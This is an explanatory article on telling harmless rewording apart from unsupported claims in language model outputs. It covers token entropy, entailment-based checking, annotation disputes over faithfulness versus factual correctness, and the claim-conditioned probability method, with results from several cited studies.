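# Distinguishing harmless wording variation from unsupported content in language model outputs

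## What has to be told apart, and how does a model choose its words?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often give it a document, such as a company report, a contract or a set of medical notes, and ask for a summary or an answer. The reader expects the output to be based on that document, which is called the source. The output's wording will usually differ from the source's because most things can be said in several ways, but it may also differ because the output contains something the source never stated. Researchers want automatic methods that flag added content but not rewording.

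Suppose the source reads "Revenue climbed 12% to £4.6 million in 2025" and the model writes "Revenue rose by 12% in 2025, driven by exports". Putting "rose" for "climbed" is wording variation: the claim, meaning the checkable statement, stays the same. "Driven by exports" is a new claim, and nothing in the source states or implies it. The company may in fact have grown through exports. Someone who has only the source cannot know, and the claim is unsupported either way. (Many papers call such content hallucination, though some keep that word for statements that are false.)

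### Tokens and sampling

Models read and write tokens, units of text that can be whole words or parts of words. When a word takes several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025, *Learning to vary*). At every step, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software picks one token from it, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the prompt and everything written so far. The tokens already written in the answer, called generated tokens, can influence each later step as much as the prompt can.

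The table below shows two such steps for the revenue sentence. The numbers are invented for illustration, and each word or figure counts as one token. Five tokens share all the probability, whereas a real model would also give a little to thousands of others.

| Probability | Next token after "Revenue" | Next token after "Revenue rose by" | Contribution to entropy (−*p* ln *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
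| 0.40 | rose | 12 | 0.37 |
| 0.30 | increased | 15 | 0.36 |
| 0.15 | grew | 9 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 | for | nearly | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | fell | 21 | 0.15 |

The simplest way to choose a token is to take the most probable one every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. The alternative is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "rose" comes up in four runs out of ten and "increased" in three. Two settings adjust the draw. The first, temperature, is a number that divides the scores before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, which raises "rose" from 0.40 to 0.56 and lowers "fell" to less than 0.01. The second setting cuts off the unlikely tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) used a common cut-off of 0.9, which means the software keeps the most probable tokens until their combined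 probability reaches 0.9 and draws only from those. This cut-off removes "fell", the only verb that contradicts the source. Among the figures, it removes "21" but keeps "15" and "9", which are both wrong.

A spread of options is not a defect in itself, since people's word choices vary too. Groot and colleagues used English passages in which about 40 people had guessed the next word at each point. When they split the people into two groups and compared the groups' word frequencies, the distributions were 0.44 apart on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Groups that small would differ somewhat by chance, but a good part of the gap exists because a writer can often choose among several suitable words.

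### Entropy

Entropy puts a number on how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For each option, multiply its probability by the logarithm of that probability; then add up the results and change the sign:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one option has probability one. It is highest when all options are equally likely, and then it equals the logarithm of the number of options, which is 1.61 nats for five options. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives a quantity that is easier to interpret, the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy.

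In each column of the table, the contributions add up to about 1.39 nats, equivalent to four equally likely options. The sums are the same because the formula contains only the probabilities, not what the words mean. Three of the verbs, with 0.85 of the probability between them, lead to the same claim, and "for" only postpones the verb ("Revenue for 2025 rose"). Among the figures, only "12" agrees with the source, and half of the probability is on numbers that contradict it. The uncertainty over the verb is therefore mostly about phrasing, while the uncertainty over the figure is about content. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that token-level uncertainty conflates the two.

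An entropy of 1.39 nats is high for a real model. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while working on competition mathematics. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) found the same general pattern in ordinary question answering, with long runs of near-certainty broken by a few open choices, though summaries of company reports may have a different profile. A method that looks for high entropy therefore examines only a few places, and it has to work out what sort of choice the model faced at each.

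Real outputs contain both kinds. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model writing a price that begins "$1,". If "699" and "499" both have high probability at that point, the price itself is in doubt. A few tokens later, after "$1,699 with", the model is choosing between "an" and "the", which makes no substantive difference.

Sometimes the way probability is split among wordings determines which answer the model gives. Yeom and colleagues show a question whose correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names. The model gave a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.131 to "C" and 0.115 to "St", each the beginning of an acceptable answer. Together with a small remainder, the correct answer had a total probability of 0.501. But greedy decoding takes the single most probable token, which was "Mos", the start of a wrong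 answer, at 0.312. The researchers saw this splitting mainly in small models and in models without instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. In large instruction-tuned models, one wording usually has nearly all of an answer's probability.

### Confidence without support

The figure in the table is both uncertain and important, but unsupported content can also have low uncertainty. After writing "Revenue rose by 12% in 2025, driven by", the model might give "exports" a probability of 0.95 (again an invented number). If the remaining 0.05 is on one other token, the entropy is only 0.2 nats, but this does not make the claim about exports any better supported. A next-token distribution describes what is likely to follow in this sort of text, while support depends on whether the source backs the claim. The model can therefore give a supported word a probability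 of only 0.40, as with "rose", and an unsupported word a probability close to 1.

In practice the two properties often go together, which is why researchers became interested in uncertainty. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) examined 2,000 answers from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using documents fetched and placed in its prompt. The rate of hallucinated answers rose with token entropy, with a correlation of 0.85. Of the answers with entropy above 1.8, 72% contained hallucinations. Of those below 0.6, 94% counted as grounded, so about 6% were confident but not grounded. The answers all came from one set of questions, so these thresholds may not apply to other material.

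Support from the source is only one of several causes of low entropy. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions also produces "I don't know" with low entropy, so entropy alone can't distinguish a refusal from a confident fact or a confident invention. Yang and colleagues found that tuning Llama models into assistants cut the effective number of next tokens by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Part of an assistant's apparent certainty therefore comes from the style of answering it learned in tuning. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found that models gave false answers with high certainty to questions they had answered correctly in six out of six tries under another prompt. Their questions came without any source document, so the finding concerns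 factual correctness, but it shows that confident errors don't always come from gaps in knowledge.

### Attention and stored knowledge

The model's internal workings might reveal where the word "exports" came from, even if its probability does not. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which information reaches the next token by two main routes, from the text in the model's context and from what training stored in its weights.

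Attention carries information from earlier text to the current position. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines it with three lists of vectors, called queries, keys and values. Each layer has many small units, called attention heads, that work in parallel. At the current position, a head forms a query and multiplies it with the key of every token so far. It divides the products by the square root of the number of entries in a key and passes them through softmax. The results are the attention weights, which sum to one. The head's output is the sum of the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In an invented example, when the model generates the figure after "rose by", one head might put 0.7 of its weight on "12" in the source, 0.2 on the rest of the source and 0.1 on the generated tokens, while another head in the same layer might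 put most of its weight on the generated tokens. Many recent models have such weights in only some of their layers. In Qwen3.5, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), one full attention layer follows every three layers of linear attention, so 15 of the 60 layers in the largest version use full attention. The linear attention layers have no such list of weights to inspect, because they fold the earlier text into a running summary. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the model can no longer directly retrieve individual tokens from that summary.

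Between the attention layers sit feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and are a main store of what the model learned in training. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noted that they hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. A feed-forward layer compares its input with thousands of learned keys and adds up the learned values attached to the keys that match. These keys and values are fixed after training, whereas the model computes those used in attention afresh for every text. The researchers took 160 keys at random from a 16-layer model and collected the training passages that activated each one most strongly. Human experts found a recognisable pattern for every key, such as passages about television shows or phrases ending in a range of times. In the upper layers, the attached values tended to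 favour the word that came next in those passages. This is how "driven by" could call up "exports" without any support from the source, since the phrase is very common in company reports. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced how two models complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one backup set of layers that could do the same job. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) adds that in Qwen2.5-7B the attention layers also help store and retrieve facts, so the two routes are not fully separate.

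### Entailment models and AUROC

Comparing meanings automatically calls for a different tool, an entailment model, which takes two texts and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither (a neutral verdict). This task is also called natural language inference, or NLI. Given the revenue source, a good entailment model should find that it implies "Revenue rose by 12% in 2025", contradicts "Revenue fell in 2025" and is neutral towards "Exports drove the growth". The first of these sentences does not imply the source in return, because it leaves out the £4.6 million. Researchers who want to know whether two texts mean the same therefore run the model in both directions and require each text to imply the other. Kossen and colleagues did this with DeBERTa, a comparatively small language model, for short answers, and used GPT-3.5 for longer ones. Either model's verdict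 is a prediction and can be wrong. Dentan and colleagues note, for instance, that entailment models trained on English text do markedly worse in other languages.

Most studies in this field report their results as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For a score meant to be higher for bad cases, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one. If three unsupported sentences score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two supported ones score 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, a high value does not show what threshold to use for flagging cases or how many flags will be false. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used the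 AUROC to evaluate token entropy as a sign of hallucination. They studied answers that four open models had written from supplied texts, with hallucinated passages marked by annotators. The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a marked passage, though it varied widely from answer to answer, and barely above 0.5 for the tokens after it. In the revenue sentence, "driven" would therefore have some chance of standing out, but "exports", the word that carries the unsupported claim, would look like any other token.

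## When does a statement count as unsupported?

Snel and Oh needed annotators' labels to measure how well entropy identifies hallucinated passages, and the annotators needed a rule for what to label. An added cause such as "driven by exports" would be easy to label. Harder cases include true statements that the source leaves out, and rewordings so loose that readers disagree about whether they still make the same claim. Every detection score depends on how the annotators decided these cases.

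### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The usual starting point is the definition in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source document. A hallucination is intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the document and extrinsic if it adds material that isn't there.

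Their example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, which names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system began its summary with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but never says he held it. Another system's summary included "the 2016 London mayoral election". The article does not give the year, so "2016" is extrinsic, even though it is correct. In the revenue example, "Revenue fell to £4.6 million" would be an intrinsic hallucination and "driven by exports" an extrinsic one.

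Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucination. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) make the same exclusion in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, where they apply the definition to individual tokens in both translations and summaries. In one of their examples, "this is not a book" is translated as "this is a book". Every word of the output has a counterpart in the source sentence, but the output contradicts the original. Zhou and colleagues do not count omission alone as hallucination, even when a translation skips the whole sentence.

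Three bilingual annotators applied these rules to machine translations. Their Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.56 for single tokens and 0.67 for whole sentences. Some of the disagreement came from ungrammatical output and specialised patent texts, but the definition also requires a good deal of judgement, because people differ over what they can infer. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President of the United States without connecting the two. If a journalist then writes "President Obama", Maynez and colleagues count the phrase as an intrinsic hallucination, though many readers would call it an obvious inference.

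### Faithfulness and factual correctness

The "2016" was correct but unsupported, so faithfulness and factual correctness are separate properties. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) formalizes them as two criteria. It covers question answering without a document, where a dataset supplies one or more short reference answers to each question. These answers form the reference, *R*, which takes the place of the source. *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference gives enough evidence for a claim *c*, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that it contradicts *c*.

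- An answer is unfaithful if it contains at least one claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ *c* does not hold.
- An answer is factually wrong if it contains at least one claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ ¬*c* holds, or which is a specific, checkable detail and false.

They distinguish four cases. The table illustrates them with a question from their data, "The River Yarra flows through which city?", whose reference answer is "Melbourne". The last answer is similar to one a model gave in the study, and the other three are invented.

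| Answer | Case | Unfaithful? | Factually wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Correct answer alone | No | No |
| Sydney | Wrong answer | Yes | Yes |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | Correct answer, false detail | Yes | Yes |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | Correct answer, true detail | Yes | No |

The criteria give different results only for the true elaboration. However, all four cases assume that the reference is correct, and the results can also differ when it is wrong. If a company report misprints its revenue, a summary that repeats the figure is faithful to the report but factually wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the reverse case, in which a passage states that water has a smell, so "water is odorless" is a hallucination even though it is true.

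Researchers who test hallucination detectors need labels for many answers, and they usually use a program that labels each answer by comparing it with the reference. Valjakka and colleagues suspected that such programs often measure faithfulness when the researchers want factual correctness. They took 300 questions from three standard datasets and collected 900 answers by having three small open models answer each question. One annotator labelled every answer for factual correctness, looking facts up on the web when the reference was not enough to decide. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (kappa 0.808). The first annotator found factual errors in 401 of the 900 answers.

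Seven language models then judged the same answers. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference did not support, and barred the judges from using outside knowledge. Another prompt was for judging factual correctness and stated that a detail is not contradicted just because the reference omits it. The next table gives the range of each judge's kappa with the human labels across the three models that wrote the answers.

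| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

Agreement rose in 19 of the 21 combinations of judge and answering model. The largest change was in GPT-5.4's verdicts on Mistral-7B's answers. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged all 153 wrong answers but also 144 of the 147 correct ones. Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed, apparently because it accepted true elaborations even when instructed not to. Llama-3-8B was too lenient under the factual-correctness prompt, missing 117 of Mistral-7B's 153 wrong answers.

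The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and more structured, which alone might have improved its results. To check, the researchers wrote a short version of it and a long version of the faithfulness prompt, then ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini. Kappa was 0.71 for the short factual-correctness prompt and 0.74 for the long one, compared with 0.41 and 0.31 for the short and long faithfulness prompts, so the difference came from the criterion. An entailment model, which can only apply the faithfulness criterion, flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers, as expected when the reference is a word or two and the answer is several sentences long.

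A further experiment tested whether elaborations caused the false alarms. The researchers took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer, without changing or moving the remaining words. People checked the results and rejected two. In the other 138 cases, the average length fell from 48 words to 16. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to accepted, and four went from accepted to flagged. Elaborations thus account for more than half of these false alarms, though answer length is a confounder because the cuts also shortened the answers.

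Here, a "false alarm" is a flag that is wrong when judged by factual correctness. Many of the same flags would be right if judged by faithfulness instead. Valjakka and colleagues did not collect human faithfulness labels, so their study cannot show which judge applies the faithfulness criterion best.

### Disputed cases

Both criteria assume that annotators can tell whether a source supports a claim, and on difficult material they often disagree. FaithBench concentrates on such material. It consists of 660 summaries by ten language models, which Bao and colleagues drew mainly from cases where automatic detectors contradicted one another. Their annotators could mark a passage as one of the following:

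- Unwanted: a clear hallucination that contradicts the source, or that adds something neither inferable from it nor true.
- Benign: a clear hallucination that world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports, so that a reader would accept or welcome it.
- Questionable: a passage whose status depends on whom one asks.

Maynez and colleagues classify the correct "2016" in the London summary as an extrinsic hallucination. It would be benign in FaithBench, where "extrinsic" covers only additions that are not factual. Figures from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even when both use the term "extrinsic".

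Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read roughly like kappa. Agreement was 0.748 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations. It fell to 0.679 when they grouped benign cases with the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when they added questionable cases as a third group. Annotators first worked alone, and their agreement was sometimes as low as zero. They then discussed their differences, which raised it considerably.

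The choice of categories also affects which models look reliable. In this deliberately difficult set, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries were hallucinated if only unwanted content counts, the fourth-best result of the ten models. Counting questionable and benign content as well raises the figure to 84% and drops the model to a tie for seventh place. This stricter standard penalises the model for adding content, much of which was acceptable to readers.

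Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, consider "benign" and "questionable" too subjective for annotators to apply consistently. They replaced them with definitions that refer to the document, *D*, and to outside knowledge, *E*, which excludes knowledge of the language itself. Two annotators then classified 2,044 summary sentences by several models, with these results:

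| Class of sentence *s* | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | *D* implies *s* | 74% |
| Contradicting | *D* implies that *s* is false | about 3% |
| Out-dependent | *D* alone does not imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do | 9% |
| Fabricated | None of the above | 12% |

Most of the remaining sentences stated no fact. Fewer than 1% had several readings that belonged in different classes, which the researchers labelled ambiguous.

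The label "out-dependent" covers both sentences that require outside knowledge to interpret the source and sentences that add outside knowledge to it. For example, an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus reports that he collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and an out-dependent sentence in the summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Only a reader who knows that the winner receives a green jacket can confirm this. If a newspaper had reported that exports drove the company's growth, "driven by exports" would also be out-dependent, although nothing in the source text about revenue supports that claim.

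Estimates of how often a sentence is ambiguous vary widely. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had linguists examine 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and 131 of them (17%) could count as faithful or unfaithful depending on the reading. This differs from Ding's figure partly because Koupaee and colleagues also count doubtful inferences and facts moved into a different context, while Ding and colleagues count only sentences or sources with more than one reading.

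Annotators sometimes overlook unsupported content, in addition to disagreeing about what counts as unsupported. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the summaries in two established collections, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each model had to give a reason and quote the first unsupported passage it found. Two reviewers then examined 141 summaries on which the models and the original label did not all agree. Where both models opposed the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 from SummEval (87%). Both models reported hallucinations in 44 summaries that the original labels had marked as free of them, and the reviewers judged that 43 of these did contain a hallucination.

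This is good evidence that the original labels contain errors, but the percentages probably make the models look better than they are. The reviewers were two of the study's authors, they used their own notions of hallucination, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding. If they still disagreed after discussion, the case was decided by a majority vote among the original label, the two models and the two reviewers. So when both models disagreed with the original label and the reviewers were split, the models won by three votes to two. However, the reviewers did not simply defer to the models. When GPT-5 Mini disagreed with both the original label and Gemini, the reviewers agreed with it in only 4 of 22 cases.

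### When does rewording change the claim?

An output claims more than its source if there is a situation in which the source is true and the output false. The entailment only has to run from source to output, so a summary may say less than its source and still be supported. This test is a better guide than the number of changed words. "Turnover went up" shares no word with "Revenue climbed" but makes the same claim. Zhou's translation reversed the meaning of its original by dropping only the word "not".

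The test works well for hypernyms, which are words for a broader category, as "boat" is for "trawler". If a trawler sank, a boat sank, but the reverse does not follow. Negation reverses the direction, so a storm that damaged no trawlers may still have damaged other boats. For example, FaithBench lists "No birds can fly" as unwanted when the source says "Penguins cannot fly". Even without negation, a broader term can be hard to judge. Koupaee and colleagues discuss a summary that used "fishing boat" where the article had "converted trawler". A trawler is a fishing boat, but it may no longer fish after conversion.

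Whether rounding a number is harmless depends on how much precision the reader needs. The revenue source supports "more than £4 million" but not "£5 million". In FaithBench, a train that was "late by 2 hours 45 minutes" becomes one that was late "by almost 3 hours", a change Bao and colleagues call questionable. This is literally true, since "almost" keeps the delay under three hours. A passenger would hardly notice the difference, but a clerk calculating compensation in quarter-hour steps could not recover the right amount from the new wording.

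Dropping a hedge clearly changes the claim. If a leaflet reads "This drug may cause drowsiness" and a summary reads "This drug causes drowsiness", the leaflet can still be accurate if the drug later proves to have no such effect, but the summary is false. FaithBench treats "The Earth was flat" as unwanted when the source reads "The Earth was believed flat". Adding a hedge passes the entailment test, because "causes" implies "may cause", but it may still mislead by making solid evidence look weak.

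Attribution works like a hedge, but some conventions allow a summary to drop it. Suppose a source reads "The chief executive said exports drove the growth" and the summary says only "Exports drove the growth". The source does not imply the summary, because the chief executive could be wrong. Ding and colleagues would still accept the summary, because they treat quotations and citations with a clear origin as reliable, as people do when reading academic papers. They require the summary to keep the uncertainty only when the origin is anonymous. A benchmark that required strict implication would label the same sentence unsupported.

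Inferences range from certain to merely plausible. If a source reports that revenue rose 12% to £4.6 million in 2025, a statement that 2024 revenue was about £4.1 million is fully supported, because it follows by arithmetic. FaithBench contains a weaker inference. A passage reports that 23% of the University of Mississippi's students are minorities and that its international students come from 90 nations, and the summary concludes that the student body is diverse. Bao and colleagues call this benign because the conclusion is reasonable, though the passage never assesses diversity. Koupaee and colleagues give an example with less support. An article reports that a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary says they jumped in and pulled him to safety. The article doesn't say how they rescued him, and they could have used a rope. The added detail reads so naturally that a checker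 could easily mistake it for a paraphrase.

### Is a true addition a fault?

Maynez and colleagues would accept hallucinated content in a summary if it improves the summary and agrees with both the document and the relevant background knowledge. They argue that people draw on background knowledge when they summarise, and that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise says that factually correct additions could improve summaries.

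A rule that forbids every addition to the source would reject much competent human writing. Maynez and colleagues had annotators examine four systems' summaries of 500 BBC articles, along with the sentences that journalists had written to introduce the same articles. They found unsupported content in 73% to 79% of each system's summaries and in 77% of the journalists' sentences. The comparison exaggerates how often people add facts when they summarize, because an introduction often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat.

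The case for strictness used to rest largely on error rates. In the same study, more than 90% of the best system's hallucinations were false, so a reader who distrusted every added statement would rarely have rejected a true one. This argument is weaker for recent models. In Ding and colleagues' study, about 6% of the sentences by GPT-5 (2025) were contradicting or fabricated, while 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. Since ambiguous sentences were rare overall, most of that 16% were probably out-dependent, meaning that outside sources confirm them.

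Another argument for strictness, independent of error rates, is that people read a summary as a report of what the document contains. If a lawyer asks what a contract says about termination and the model adds a correct rule from general law, the lawyer may wrongly conclude that the contract contains that rule. So the intended use matters more than any general verdict on additions. Valjakka and colleagues show that the faithfulness criterion fits general-knowledge questions badly, but they accept that it is often the right target for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents.

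A system could also keep a useful addition and tell the reader that it comes from outside the document. It would have to recognise such additions, but the language models that Ding and colleagues tested as judges mostly mistook them for supported statements.

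## Can word probabilities separate wording from content?

Checking every sentence by hand is slow, and careful annotators still disagree. A model's own probabilities take much less work to get, because the software already computes them to generate the text. The simplest detector flags each word the model gave a low probability, or each point where the next-token entropy was high. It works poorly, mainly because a low probability can have several causes, most of them harmless.

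### False alarms from raw probabilities

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) measures how badly this detector performs. Its dataset, HalluEntity, divides 157 ChatGPT biographies into 18,785 short pieces, such as "was born", "on" and "March 9, 1941". GPT-4o labelled the pieces using earlier fact-checks against Wikipedia, and people corrected the labels. About 15% of the pieces were labelled hallucinated, meaning that Wikipedia did not support them. The researchers then recorded the probability that each of seventeen open models gave to each word in the biographies.

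With Llama 3 8B, low probability and high entropy both had an AUROC of 0.57. At the threshold that best balanced precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of hallucinated pieces that get flagged), entropy caught 86% of the hallucinated pieces, but only 17% of its flags were right. Flagging every piece would have given a precision of 15%. Using larger models hardly improved these results.

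Part of the trouble is that uncertainty and hallucinations were concentrated in different parts of the sentence. In these biographies, 9% of the first six words of a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 25% in the middle and 36% of the last six. The models, however, were least certain at the start of a sentence, where a writer could begin in many ways, and became more certain as it went on. Using low probability to flag errors therefore produced false alarms early in the sentence and missed errors near its end.

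Yeh and colleagues also tried scores that weight some tokens more than others. Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) multiplies each token's negative log-probability by how much the sentence's meaning changes when that token is deleted. It reached 0.67, but it underrates names such as "Santa Cruz", because deleting half the name barely changes the measured meaning. Focus reached 0.78. It scores only names and other keywords, corrects for how rare each word is in general, and passes some of the uncertainty of earlier tokens on to later ones. Some of its lead probably comes from skipping words like "is" and "on", which HalluEntity counts as correct pieces. It still flagged many accurate names.

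HalluEntity may make probabilities look worse than they are, because the 17 models were scoring ChatGPT's text rather than their own. A model can give a word a low probability because it would have worded the sentence differently. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* that such substitute models bias the results. They used each model's own probabilities and tried to remove the harmless part of the uncertainty before scoring anything.

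### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three things a model can be unsure about as it writes the next word:

- Claim type or order: which claim to make now. In a biography, the next words might give the year in which someone graduated or the subject they studied.
- Surface form: which words to use for the claim, such as "art" or "painting".
- Claim value: which piece of information to state. The subject might be painting, acting or sculpture.

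In the revenue sentence, "for" is a matter of order, "rose", "increased" and "grew" are different surface forms, and "12", "15" and "9" are different values. Only uncertainty about the value suggests that the statement may be false, so the researchers designed a score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), that leaves out the rest. It is the probability of the chosen word's meaning, given the earlier words and given that the model is making this type of claim:

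CCP = P(meaning | earlier words, claim type)

By the definition of conditional probability, this equals the probability of the meaning and the claim type together, divided by the probability of the claim type. Fadeeva and colleagues assume that each meaning belongs to only one claim type, so the top of the fraction is just the probability of the meaning. Several words can share a meaning, and several meanings can share a claim type, so both parts of the fraction are sums over words:

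CCP = Σ *p*(words with the same meaning) / Σ *p*(words of the same claim type)

An entailment model decides which words belong in each sum. The procedure for one word is as follows:

1. Take the ten most probable words at that position. When a word has several tokens, the software first extends the candidates until they are whole words.
2. Put each alternative in place of the chosen word, stop the text there, and ask the entailment model how this version relates to the original.
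3. If the new version entails the original, count the alternative as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, count it as the same type of claim with a different value. If the verdict is neutral, treat the alternative as the start of some other claim and drop it.
4. Divide the probability of the same-meaning words by the probability of the same-meaning and contradicting words together.

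The table applies these steps to the revenue sentence, on the assumption that the entailment model makes no mistakes.

| Chosen word | Same meaning | Contradicting | Dropped | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | rose, increased, grew (0.85) | fell (0.05) | for (0.10) | 0.85 / 0.90 = 0.94 |
| 12 | 12 (0.40) | 15, 9, 21 (0.50) | nearly (0.10) | 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44 |

The two words have the same probability, 0.40, and the same entropy, but CCP is more than twice as high for "rose". To score a whole claim, the researchers multiply the CCPs of its words and subtract the product from one. If every other word in "Revenue rose by 12%" has a CCP of 1, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.94 × 0.44, or 0.58. With raw probabilities, it would be 1 − 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.84. The benefit of CCP is clearer if the model is certain of the figure and unsure only about the verb. The uncertainty is then 0.06 with CCP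 and 0.60 with raw probabilities.

Dropping neutral alternatives is a weakness of CCP. It works in the case of "for", but two rival pieces of information do not always contradict each other. Suppose the language model gives "exports" and "acquisitions" a probability of 0.5 each after "driven by". Growth can have two causes, so a strict entailment model would label the alternatives neutral, and CCP would be 1 even though the language model is evenly split between them. Fadeeva's own example has the same problem, because a person can study both painting and sculpture. CCP needs an entailment model that labels such pairs as contradictions.

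Fadeeva and colleagues also set CCP to 1 for function words such as "by" and "the", which they take from a standard list in the NLTK library. The list includes "not", "up" and "down", so a model could split its probability evenly between "Revenue was up" and "Revenue was down" without affecting the score at that word.

### How well CCP did on biographies

To test CCP, Fadeeva and colleagues asked several models for biographies of 100 famous people and had GPT-4 split the answers into individual claims. FactScore, a program that checks claims against Wikipedia, labelled each English claim as supported or not. The next table compares AUROCs on these labels.

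| Model | CCP | Best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The other scores were the claim's raw probability, its perplexity (a length-adjusted form of that probability), the highest token entropy in the claim, and the model's answer when asked whether its claim was true. CCP performed best for all four models, but none of the scores ranked claims very reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo may have done worst because OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens.

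CCP's most favourable result comes from 100 Vicuna claims that people checked against Wikipedia. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for token entropy and 0.72 for FactScore, which can consult Wikipedia while CCP cannot. Only about 30 of the claims were unsupported, so these figures are rough. The sample also seems easy, because with FactScore's labels CCP scored 0.74 on it but 0.66 on all 3,617 Vicuna claims. On Chinese, Arabic and Russian claims, all labelled by people, CCP scored between 0.56 and 0.68 and beat the next-best score by 0.01 to 0.05.

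CCP erred in both directions on individual claims. It gave the highest possible uncertainty, 1.0, to the claim that Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute, which the annotators accepted. It gave only 0.185 to the claim that Hawking showed an early aptitude for science, which they rejected because his early school results were unremarkable.

The researchers then varied one part of the method at a time, using Vicuna's biographies. The text given to the entailment model mattered most. In the standard version, the model receives only the earlier words that belong to the claim, and the AUROC is 0.66. With no earlier words it fell to 0.64, and with the whole sentence up to that point it fell to 0.59. When two long texts differ only in their last word, the entailment model tends to classify one as entailing the other, whatever the word is. Scoring function words like any others lowered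 the AUROC by 0.03, and considering five alternatives instead of ten lowered it by 0.02.

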